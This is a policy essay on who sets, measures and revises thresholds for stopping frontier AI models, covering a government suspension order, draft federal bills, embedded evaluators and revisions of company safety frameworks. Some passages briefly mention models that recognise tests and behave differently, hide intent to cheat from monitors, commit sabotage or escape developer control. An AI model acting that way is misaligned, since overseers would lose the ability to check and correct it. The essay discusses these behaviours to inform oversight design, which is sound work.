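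Anthropic complied with the order but objected to both the judgment and the procedure. It called the flaw narrow, said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same help, and warned that the government's standard would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied it to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

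The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) lists the nineteen-day shutdown among several federal actions that summer that had no public criteria.

### What a published threshold would have changed

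If a threshold had been announced in May, testers could have settled much of this dispute. For example, if the rule had covered any flaw that gives users more help with cyberattacks than existing tools do, Anthropic's defence would have depended on its claim about GPT-5.5. Testers could have checked that claim by giving both models the same tasks.

If the rule had instead set an absolute level of help, and Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, both models would have been on the same side of the threshold. The government would then have had to act against both or neither. Under either rule, officials could not have singled out one company without explaining the difference.

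The industry has since drafted a scale that could serve such a rule. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes the Frontier Model Forum's proposal, which scores a method of bypassing safeguards from zero to three on how much it helps an attacker, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The amount of help matters most, and help that attackers can already get elsewhere scores zero. If Anthropic's account was accurate, the Fable 5 flaw would have scored at or near zero for help. But the Forum represents developers, and the scale's baseline rises as models improve. The Forum also advises against relying on the draft during the comment period, which ends on 21 December.

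A published threshold would not have fixed the order's remedy, which distinguished users by nationality. Nationality has little to do with whether someone would misuse the model, and the order covered a British hospital but not an American criminal. The rule would also have needed to state in advance what action to take when a model crossed the threshold, such as limiting access to vetted customers, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

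Governments can publish a threshold without revealing their tests. De Mooy points out that export rules have long listed the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that make a product subject to controls, while agencies kept their assessment methods classified. A comparable rule for AI could name the cyber abilities that trigger a review and keep the test tasks secret. That secrecy would also make it harder for a developer to train a model for the test.

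In a Semafor commentary, Reed doubts that officials have much to publish, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. That is a fair objection to promising safety, but not to setting a threshold for review, which only lets a developer know when the government will look more closely. Dangers that nobody has listed are harder to handle. Officials need some power to act on them, which they could limit by giving written reasons and setting an expiry date.

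### Should developers decide?

The argument for leaving decisions to developers runs roughly like this:

1. Good decisions about a model require detailed knowledge of it, often at short notice.
2. Its developer has the training records, the internal tests and months of experience with the model.
3. The developer can restrict the model immediately, while an agency needs a legal procedure.
4. An accident would hurt the developer too, so it wants to avoid one.
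5. So the developer should decide.

The argument against starts from the same evidence and looks at the developer's motives:

1. Test results often leave open whether a model is dangerous.
2. People who profit from a release tend to read such results favourably.
3. The developer keeps most of the profit, while others suffer much of any harm.
4. Outsiders can't easily check the developer's reading, because the details are confidential.
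5. So a developer that decides alone will take risks that the public would reject.

The premise about knowledge usually holds, but it failed before the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI underestimated its own model. The premise about speed also needs qualifying, because OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to stop an agent in September, although a court or an agency would have taken longer.

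Developers sometimes hold a model back, which is consistent with the premise about motives. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic has delayed its next model. But a company has more reason to publicise a costly delay than a warning it discounted, so these examples don't show how it handles close cases.

The argument for giving developers these roles also does not fully support its conclusion, because an agency can obtain a developer's test records, while the developer would still have a financial interest in the outcome. The premises do support letting developers run tests and stop their own models immediately. Setting the threshold in advance and allowing a stopped model to resume do not require that speed, so outsiders can take part in both.

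### Overseers who cannot judge for themselves

Transferring a power to outsiders helps only if they can use it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that oversight rests on an assumption that theorists rarely state, namely that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee. The argument can be set out like this:

1. An overseer must be able to tell whether a system is acting acceptably.
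2. If the overseer has to take the word of the system or its developer, the oversight isn't independent.
3. As systems become more capable than their overseers, the overseers lose the ability to judge for themselves.
4. So oversight weakens as systems become more capable.

The premise about capability is too strong, because people can often check a result that they couldn't produce. A weak chess player can see who won a game between masters, and testers can count the steps of a simulated attack that they couldn't carry out. Rost partly allows for this by saying that oversight suffers most where overseers have to follow the reasoning under review, and less where they only have to intervene from outside, for instance by shutting a system down.

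Counting results doesn't work if a model recognises the test and behaves differently. Rost argues that even full access to the model's parameters and training logs does not solve this problem. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that it is also getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

To see whether existing oversight already shows this strain, Rost asks the same six questions about six arrangements:

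- Do those in charge justify their decisions in terms the people affected could accept?
- Can an independent body obtain information, demand explanations and impose consequences?
- Can someone outside correct or halt the system?
- Can the people affected contest decisions?
- Does authority sit at the level where it works best?
- Does the arrangement keep working if one part fails?

Each answer is rated strong, adequate, strained or failing, for a total of 36 ratings. The arrangements, ordered by how far the AI surpasses its overseers, are software for criminal sentencing, American regulation of AI medical devices, the EU AI Act, international nuclear inspection, the UK's AI Security Institute and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers.

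COMPAS, the sentencing software, is only marginally better than untrained volunteers at predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court could not check the software's method because the maker treated it as a trade secret, so the court allowed judges to use it only as advice. Rost rates three of six criteria as strained (public justification, accountability and defendants' ability to contest the result) and the other three as adequate. Forcing the maker to disclose the method would largely fix the justification problem, but defendants would also need a formal right to contest the result.

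The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, does better. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, most of them narrow enough for its reviewers to assess. Rost rates its accountability as strong because it demands evidence before approval, collects reports of harm afterwards and can take a device off the market.

Rost finds that public justification and the ability to contest decisions come under strain most consistently across the six cases. The power to correct a system and the resilience of the arrangement depend more on how well people designed the arrangement.

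This suggests, but doesn't establish, that capability causes the strain. One person devised the framework and gave all the ratings. The voluntary commitments combine the most capable systems with the weakest rules, and Rost acknowledges that the sample can't separate these two explanations. Nuclear inspection involves no AI and serves only as an analogy.

The sentencing case also fits the theory poorly. Rost writes that it would count against the proposed pattern if justification and contestability failed first where the AI is weak. Both are already strained, though not failing, for COMPAS, the weakest system in the sample. Secrecy and the lack of a right to object were enough to cause the strain, without any gap in ability.

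An agency with FDA-like powers over frontier models would be a better test of Rost's pattern. If the agency's accountability stayed strong, the pattern would be in doubt.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They address the problem of access without creating an agency. Amodei proposed them in September 2026, and Anthropic committed to the idea on its own. Amodei says that by November the company had begun working with such evaluators, and that the White House accord advocates similar steps for the whole industry.

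In the commentary *AI*, Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs employee, explains that Amodei's model is bank supervision, in which examiners work on site. Someone who sees only a finished AI model can't tell how the company trained it, who overruled a warning, or what employees use it for.

METR, an outside evaluator, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Nobody could have measured this from a released model, because it concerns the company's research. The result is close to the doubling that Anthropic set as its own threshold for AI research, although the two quantities may not be identical. METR can report the result, but Anthropic decides whether it crosses the threshold and what to do about it.

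Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can give. Today's best practice reaches only the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. Auditors at the highest level could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, because a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days.

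Evaluators are less independent if the company they evaluate can replace them. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have every frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of its tests and risk reports, which would make the findings harder to ignore. In a letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other organisations object that voluntary arrangements let companies decide how much access evaluators get, and call for mandatory audits against government standards.

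### What the federal proposals would change

In October 2026, the press reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill. The company told Bloomberg (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*) that the draft represented its June policy framework. In that framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test for catastrophic risks, publish what they find and answer to an agency with the authority to act. Amodei's November essay went further than the draft.

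*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes a government hazard scale modelled on those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The document is unsigned and has no named issuer, so readers can't tell whose commitment it represents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have introduced the American AI Security Act, which would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release.

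| Proposal | Who sets the threshold | Who measures | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress: an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Registered evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Amodei's November principles | A qualified agency | Agencies or licensed third parties, with embedded evaluators | The government, even during training |
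| FRONTIER Act | The developer, in its published framework | Auditors and licensed verifiers | The government, in an emergency |
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, by regulation | The NSA | The government, within a fixed review period |
| Hazard-scale framework | Federal agencies together | Federal examiners inside the company | Not stated |

Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator would have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department after identifying an imminent threat from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The department would then have to bring its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who could order a suspension. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that no other federal body could order a developer to stop.

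Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not have suspended Fable 5 with a letter, so Anthropic would have had the procedure it asked for in June. But "imminent" is a very demanding standard for evidence about capabilities, because a test can show that a model could help with an attack but not that somebody is about to use it for one. Anthropic and OpenAI added their safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out danger, and the draft would not have let a judge order any restriction on that basis. The procedure also would not stop an agent that has already escaped, because the damage could be done before the 72 hours ended.

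Requiring several bodies to agree before stopping a model also changes how often the system makes mistakes. Suppose an evaluator, the Commerce Department and a judge each recognise 80% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 5% of safe ones, and that their judgments are independent. If all three had to agree, they would stop about 51% of the dangerous models (0.8^3) and almost none of the safe ones. If any of them could act alone, they would stop more than 99% of the dangerous models but also about 14% of the safe ones.

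In practice the judge and the department would use the evaluator's evidence, so their errors would overlap. The chain would then stop between 51% and 80% of the dangerous models, but a danger the evaluator missed would never reach a judge. The draft therefore suits a country that fears wrongful suspensions more than missed dangers.

Amodei's November principles reverse much of this. According to Parekh, an agency would administer the capability thresholds and could block a training run as well as a release, even without an imminent threat. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. Amodei had considered limiting the computation that companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers thresholds because they reward developers for making a model safer. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. OpenAI's essay, published the same day, also proposed capability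 thresholds but named no government role or means of enforcement.

The hazard-scale framework would give developers the least say in setting the threshold. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and match safeguards to each level. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards while developers build the models. The framework doesn't specify who could halt a model that failed, and the civil penalties it sets out concern military and intelligence uses.

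Six months is also ambitious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

### When the reviewers run out of time

The institute commented on a proposal that would require a federal centre to evaluate each model before release but would not let the centre block it. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. The American AI Security Act has a similar exception. It gives the NSA 30 days for its review, which can be extended by another 30, and permits release if the government doesn't finish in time.

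Suppose an agency has two review teams, and each takes 30 days to review a model. Together they can review about 24 models a year. If developers submit 40 and the law lets them release models before review is complete, the staff shortage exposes the public to about 16 unreviewed models. If the law makes developers wait, the shortage delays them instead, and the backlog after a year is about 16 models, or eight months of work. Lawmakers can also let the agency review the most capable models first, and a training compute threshold can help the agency choose them.

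The writer behind Amuse on X compares AI reviews with bridge inspections, arguing that if only three firms may inspect and each appointment takes nine months, the shortage works like a ban. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, examine the market for AI verifiers every year for capacity, barriers to entry and independence.

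### Capture, federal limits and a ban

Critics warn of two kinds of "capture". Amuse on X fears that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from new competitors. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear that a regulator will approve what the leading companies want to do, so that the companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026).

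Licensing more verifiers shortens the queue but makes it easier for a company to find a lenient one. If the government assigned verifiers, companies could not choose their own, however many were licensed.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's November essay but distrusts Anthropic's lobbying. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, its October draft, which did none of what the essay recommends. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Amodei now wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

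Opponents of federal limits argue that rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones continue. Trump regards the AI industry as critical to global competition and the stock market, according to the Associated Press. The argument is strongest against limits that bind only American developers and do little for safety, and weaker against a duty to test, which burdens developers far less than a pause. The administration also complicated its position by shutting down two models ten days after it rejected mandatory licensing on 2 June.

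In a survey cited by Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, expects agreement in some areas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Amodei's proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

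The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes further than any of these proposals. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist. One argument for stopping comes from Westover and Sheffield, who say that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so approving models one at a time is bound to fail. Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build such systems first, and that companies can build AI safely. The disagreement depends on whether other countries would stop too and whether safety research can keep up while development continues.

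Under a ban, regulators would not have to weigh each model's risks, but they would still have to measure what it can do. Models already surpass most people at some tasks and fail at others, so someone would have to decide which combination of abilities makes a system superintelligent, and test for it before the system exists. The pause would be easier to enforce because regulators could define it by training compute. But it would last only until Congress passed comprehensive rules, which would have to assign the same four powers.

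## How the rules themselves are revised

Rules for future AI systems are partly guesses, so somebody needs the power to change them. The company in the invented protocol guessed that real danger begins at 20 simulated break-ins, and a year of experience might show that the right number is 10 or 35. If nobody can change the number, the rule goes out of date, as fixed compute thresholds do. But a company that can change it at will could raise the threshold to 25 on the day a model scores 23, so the rule would not constrain it.

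A company can sincerely want a strict rule in January and want to drop it in March. Suppose its promise to hold back any model that scores 20 or more brings in $50 million of business from cautious customers. The next model has a 10% chance of reaching 20, and holding it back would cost $200 million. In January the promise is expected to cost $20 million, so it is worth making. In March the model scores 23. The company already has the $50 million, and it now gains by changing the rule unless doing so would cost more than $200 million. Customers who expect this won't pay for the promise. A company can therefore benefit from making its own rules hard to loosen, provided it can still correct real mistakes.

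In a planned revision, the people who write the rule settle beforehand when they will review it, what evidence will count and who will decide. Every January, for example, an outside panel could compare the test scores of released models with records of real break-ins and adjust the threshold. Revision under pressure starts when a new model, an accident or a competitor forces a review, and the people who need a particular answer also choose the evidence. They may still choose the right threshold, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they have.

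### Computer export limits, 1996 to 2006

The United States has already tried to maintain a performance threshold for a fast-moving technology. In the 1990s, the government required American companies to get a licence to sell powerful computers to countries it considered a security concern, because such machines helped with weapons design. Officials measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows limits for countries such as China, India and Russia, from two reports by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), both titled *Export Controls* (2000 and 2002).

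| Date | Computers above this level needed a licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| February 2006 | A new limit in a new unit, weighted teraflops |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average, but the changes came unevenly. The January 1996 limits stood for three and a half years. The President then announced four changes in 18 months. The first two, in July 1999 and February 2000, came before the 28,000 limit. A separate rule required exporters to notify the Commerce Department of sales above 12,500 MTOPS. In August 2000 the President announced that this level would also rise to 28,000, but the increase took effect only in February 2001, after he had announced the next licensing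 limit.

President Clinton justified his increases by citing the extraordinary pace of change in the computer industry. The Bush administration argued in 2002 that other countries would sell these machines if American firms didn't. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the administration expected computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors to flood the market that year. Auditors can check this kind of argument, and an earlier check had not supported it. In 1998 GAO testified that foreign manufacturers had no effect on American sales, and that countries such as China could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers (GAO's *Export Controls*).

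A defence law of November 1997 required the President to send Congress a report justifying each change to the limit. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply the computers, every military use for them, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO found that the two reports from 2000 covered only some of the military uses and didn't connect them to national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the January 2001 change inadequately justified, and GAO reached the same verdict on the 2002 increase. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the latest report still didn't fully meet the three requirements. The law gave nobody the power to reject an inadequate justification. The August 2000 limit took effect immediately, GAO's criticism followed in December, and the President raised the limit again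 the next month.

Raising the limit may nonetheless have been sensible, because by 1999 people were getting around it by linking ordinary computers into clusters. These clusters reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the President set the following year. Government experts and industry representatives told GAO that MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure, partly because it ignored clustering. A Commerce Department advisory committee had looked at three alternative measures, but none solved that problem. GAO recommended a panel of experts. The Commerce and Defense Departments replied that they were already reviewing the matter, but they produced no documents when GAO asked for them.

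The new unit of measurement arrived more than five years later. Between the first reports of large clusters and its arrival, Presidents changed the threshold five times, although it had little to do with how much computing power a determined buyer could assemble. Lawmakers who plan to revise a training compute threshold could make the same mistake, since developers can also add capability through inference compute or distillation. Reviewers should therefore check whether the measured quantity still tracks the danger before they decide what the threshold should be.

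### What Anthropic dropped, and what it added

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic explains its reasoning in a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, calling safety a "collective action problem" because the overall risk depends on several developers. A rough calculation partly supports this, since a pause by one developer would reduce the risk, but only slightly. If five developers each create an independent 2% chance of a catastrophe in a year, the total chance is 9.6%. If one of them pauses, the total falls to 7.8%, though it would fall less if the others sped up to take its customers.

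Making the pause depend on Anthropic's lead is harder to defend. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a significant lead. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has one. It could instead have promised to pause whenever its main rivals accepted the same duty. That would also have addressed the collective action problem and given the rivals a reason to accept it.

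*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the dispute that followed. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized version 3, saying it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that Anthropic's separate compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on models used only inside the company. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices, including support for SB 53, aggressive filtering of biological requests and the delay of Mythos. Thezvi accepts that these were real sacrifices, but they are evidence of what Anthropic chose to do under its present leadership and finances. People want a binding rule for when a company would choose otherwise.

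Anthropic also dropped a threshold that it had never finished defining. Version 2.2 of its scaling policy listed cyber abilities that might need stronger safeguards, such as finding chains of unknown software flaws, but said the exact threshold and the safeguards were "not clear at present". Version 3.0 removed the category without settling either point. Two months later, the company had no cyber threshold in the policy to apply to Mythos Preview, so it restricted access at its own discretion. A deadline might have helped. For instance, the policy could have included a provisional threshold that would take effect if the company hadn't agreed on a better one by a certain date.

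Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals in place of the old commitments. One goal, set in February, was to build a method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal's original wording, its target date of 1 January 2027 and the company's "moderate confidence" of success. It also records that the company completed the goal on 6 October, based on a comparison with bounty programmes it ran between April and September. Keeping the old text public makes it difficult to change a goal unnoticed. But the goal, as published, does not restrict any model if the work is late.

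Anthropic has kept revising its policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on what had changed since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, and changes to how the company reviews and redacts such reports. Readers therefore don't have to compare versions to find the changes.

### OpenAI changed its practice before its text

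Eleven days after provisionally rating Astra Critical in August 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" its Preparedness Framework and promised to develop the framework to cover training as well as deployment (OpenAI). Models were by then approaching or crossing thresholds that the framework had first set years earlier (The Free Press Journal). OpenAI was revising its rules under pressure, but it used the revision to tighten its practice by extending monitoring and isolating its research systems.

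The written rules took longer. On 28 September OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and stage reviews. At the start of December, version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, still appeared to be the latest full text. OpenAI kept applying the old levels in the meantime. It rated Astra Critical in September and on 5 November gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, which it released to a small group of vetted customers for finding and exploiting security flaws (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

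Changing practice before the written rules was reasonable in an emergency, since a drafting committee could have delayed safeguards that OpenAI needed at once. But outsiders have to piece together the current rules from a series of blog posts, and a company can drop a practice described in a post without amending anything. There is also a dispute over who applies the rules. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, while the company says the team remains.

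A company can also narrow a commitment without revising any document. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to embed evaluators and give them access close to an employee's. In November, OpenAI signed agreements giving four evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. OpenAI calls them a first phase, so it could still close the gap.

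Both companies now keep two sets of rules, one written for the law and a voluntary one that sometimes goes further. OpenAI says in its Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document, that it will keep developing the voluntary Preparedness Framework separately and may define catastrophic risk differently there (OpenAI). Keeping the stricter rules voluntary lets a company adopt a new safeguard without creating a legal duty it may regret, which probably makes it more willing to experiment, but it also makes those rules easier to withdraw than the legal ones.

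### Changing the law in Brussels and Sacramento

The EU's legislature expected the training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to become outdated, so Article 51 of the AI Act directs the European Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission drafts the amendment itself, as a delegated act, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states) objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, it roughly doubles during a six-month wait, which is tolerable for a threshold that covers a wide range of models.

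The Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold in Article 51 as of July 2026, according to its own published copy. The Act specifies who can change the threshold and gives some guidance on the evidence, but sets no date by which the Commission must reconsider it. An outdated threshold would therefore remain in force until the Commission chose to act.

A change that lies outside the Commission's delegated power requires new legislation. In 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In May 2026, the Parliament and the Council adopted an amending law that postponed the duties for those systems, partly because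 the standards weren't ready. The first standard appeared that October. The original timetable was a kind of planned revision, with a fixed date for stricter rules to begin, but keeping to it would have required companies to comply without the standards they needed.

California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The department can't change the threshold of 10^26 operations itself. This protects companies from sudden changes and makes it harder to loosen the rules quietly, but the legislature can ignore the recommendations.

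The law also covers changes that companies make to their own rules. A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year, and if it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. As with the computer export limits, nobody has to approve the reasons. The difference is that a developer can face penalties for failing to follow its published framework, so it can't ignore the old text while it prepares a new one.

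Ziosi calls this approach "trust but verify". Companies design their own risk management because they hold most of the technical knowledge, and they disclose evidence that the state can check and use for later laws. Ziosi concludes from the first year that California must still strengthen the organisations able to evaluate models, obtain enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that take over AI research. The first two affect every later revision, because if companies report few incidents and few outsiders can test their models, the annual review will rest largely on what the companies choose to say about themselves.

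Ziosi also warns that early decisions, such as which companies the law covers and how detailed their frameworks must be, will shape California's approach for years. Even a law designed to be revised with experience can become hard to change, because companies and officials build their routines around its first version.

### A limit tied to human ability

Some recent proposals call for limits that are designed to change. *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (Newton, 2026) reports that participants at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, were already debating in early October whether to cap how smart a language model may be. In their November essay for OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques increases and as human capabilities grow. They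 argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

The essay contains no number and doesn't name anyone to enforce the limit. Altman called it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, drily implies that Altman could do something about the pace himself, since he runs one of the leading developers.

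Whether the limit restrains developers depends on whether "human capabilities" means what people can do unaided or what they can do with AI tools. Suppose an unaided person scores 100 on some common scale of ability, and the limit is 1.5 times the human score. If only unaided people count, the limit stays at 150. But suppose AI tools count, and people who work with a model can do 80% of what the model can do. With a model at 150 they reach 120, which raises the limit to 180. Each round multiplies the limit by 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2, so after ten rounds it is about 930. Developers would always be within the limit, because it would rise indefinitely as models improved.

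A serious reason to count people with their tools is that they would be the ones supervising the model. But then their ability to supervise it is what matters, and a regulator could test that directly. OpenAI proposes something similar for the first threshold, where the criteria would focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For instance, a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

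A fixed monitoring standard would not rise merely because models improved. For example, a regulator could have testers plant 59 attempts at sabotage in a model's work and require the monitors to catch all of them. Monitors that catch 95% of such attempts or fewer would pass at most about 5% of the time. The same standard would become harder to meet as models got better at hiding what they do, as a safety limit should. The test would still depend on planted sabotage resembling real sabotage, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

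Perplexity, which OpenAI favours as the main measure of ability, is a weaker reference point, partly because it depends on how a developer's software divides text into tokens. To calculate it, developers average the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to each token of a text, then raise e to that average. If a model's negative logarithms add up to 200 for a passage divided into 100 tokens, its perplexity is e^2, or 7.4. If another company's model predicts the whole passage equally well but divides it into 80 tokens, its perplexity is e^2.5, or 12.2. Companies could agree to measure per character instead, but they would also need to use the same text and keep it out of training.

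OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between developers and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity over time but used internal code for the figures, so outsiders can't verify them. If a rule set its limit in perplexity, whoever chooses the text and the software would therefore control part of the revision.

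### Devices that make a change credible

The simplest method is to publish the reasons for a change, but the computer export limits show that this does little on its own. Reasons are more useful if they must be published before the change takes effect and must answer questions that someone else set. Congress set such questions in 1997, but the President's answers came too late for anyone to act on them.

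Requiring outside approval to loosen a rule addresses the company's temptation in March more directly, because the company can no longer grant itself the exception. The approver needs to know enough to judge the request and must decide by a deadline. An easier alternative is to let the company loosen its rules freely, but never for the model that prompted the change. In the invented protocol, the company could then raise its threshold to 25 in March, but the model that scored 23 would remain under the old threshold of 20. The company would lose most of its commercial reason to raise the threshold. If the old threshold was too strict, this restriction would hold back one harmless model.

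Many safety rules should be easier to tighten than to loosen, since a company may need to act within hours of an accident. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes something similar for public policy, with agreed safeguards adopted now and strengthened as capabilities evolve. But this asymmetry can tighten a threshold even when the evidence as a whole favours no change. Suppose that each year new evidence is equally likely to favour halving the threshold or doubling it, and that the company adopts every halving but gets approval for only half of the doublings. Over six years it will on average halve the threshold three times and double it one and a half times, which leaves the threshold at about a third of its starting level.

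Expiry dates can correct this drift. An emergency tightening of a rule could lapse after six months unless a reviewer confirms it. The company could then act at once but would have to defend the change later. The EU also set an expiry date on the Commission's power to amend the compute threshold. That power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it.

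Any rule with an expiry date needs a default that applies if the review isn't finished in time, because somebody usually gains from delay. If the invented threshold of 20 expired in January with nothing to replace it, a developer that disliked it could escape it by prolonging the review until February. If the threshold fell to 10 instead, the developer would want the review to finish on time, but an opponent of the company would have a reason to stall it. The default also has to be one that the authorities will enforce. Europe's legislators moved the date for duties whose standards weren't ready.

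## Testing a governance protocol before it is needed

Often the only evidence that a governance protocol works is that nothing has gone wrong so far. This is weak evidence, because if no dangerous model has come along yet, the protocol has had no chance to fail.

Years without an accident are weak evidence that a governance protocol works, as an invented example shows. Reviewers think a protocol is equally likely to be good, catching 90% of dangerous models, or poor, catching 50%. A dangerous model arrives in one year out of ten, and any that slips through causes a visible accident. The chance of a year without an accident is then 99% with a good protocol and 95% with a poor one. Five such years raise the probability that the protocol is good from 50% to only 55%. If testers instead try the protocol on one model they know to be dangerous, and it catches the model, the probability rises to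 64%. It would take about 14 accident-free years to raise it as much. Real accident-free years are even weaker evidence, because some failures go unnoticed and because the record covers earlier models, which may differ from new ones.

### Compliance, good drafting and surprise

There are three separate questions about a protocol: whether the company complies with it, whether its text is adequate, and whether the company would cope with something its authors never imagined.

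xAI's framework committed the company to sharing evaluation results, but xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for such results, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. An auditor can establish a breach like that from public documents. Compliance says little, however, if the company can weaken the text. xAI's draft framework had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests exceeded them. The final version, from August 2025, had no such thresholds, so there was nothing left to breach.

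An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Officials had prepared for a pandemic, but they had not anticipated a virus that people spread without symptoms, and the preparations proved ineffective against COVID-19. An audit in 2019 could have found every department following the plan without revealing this weakness.

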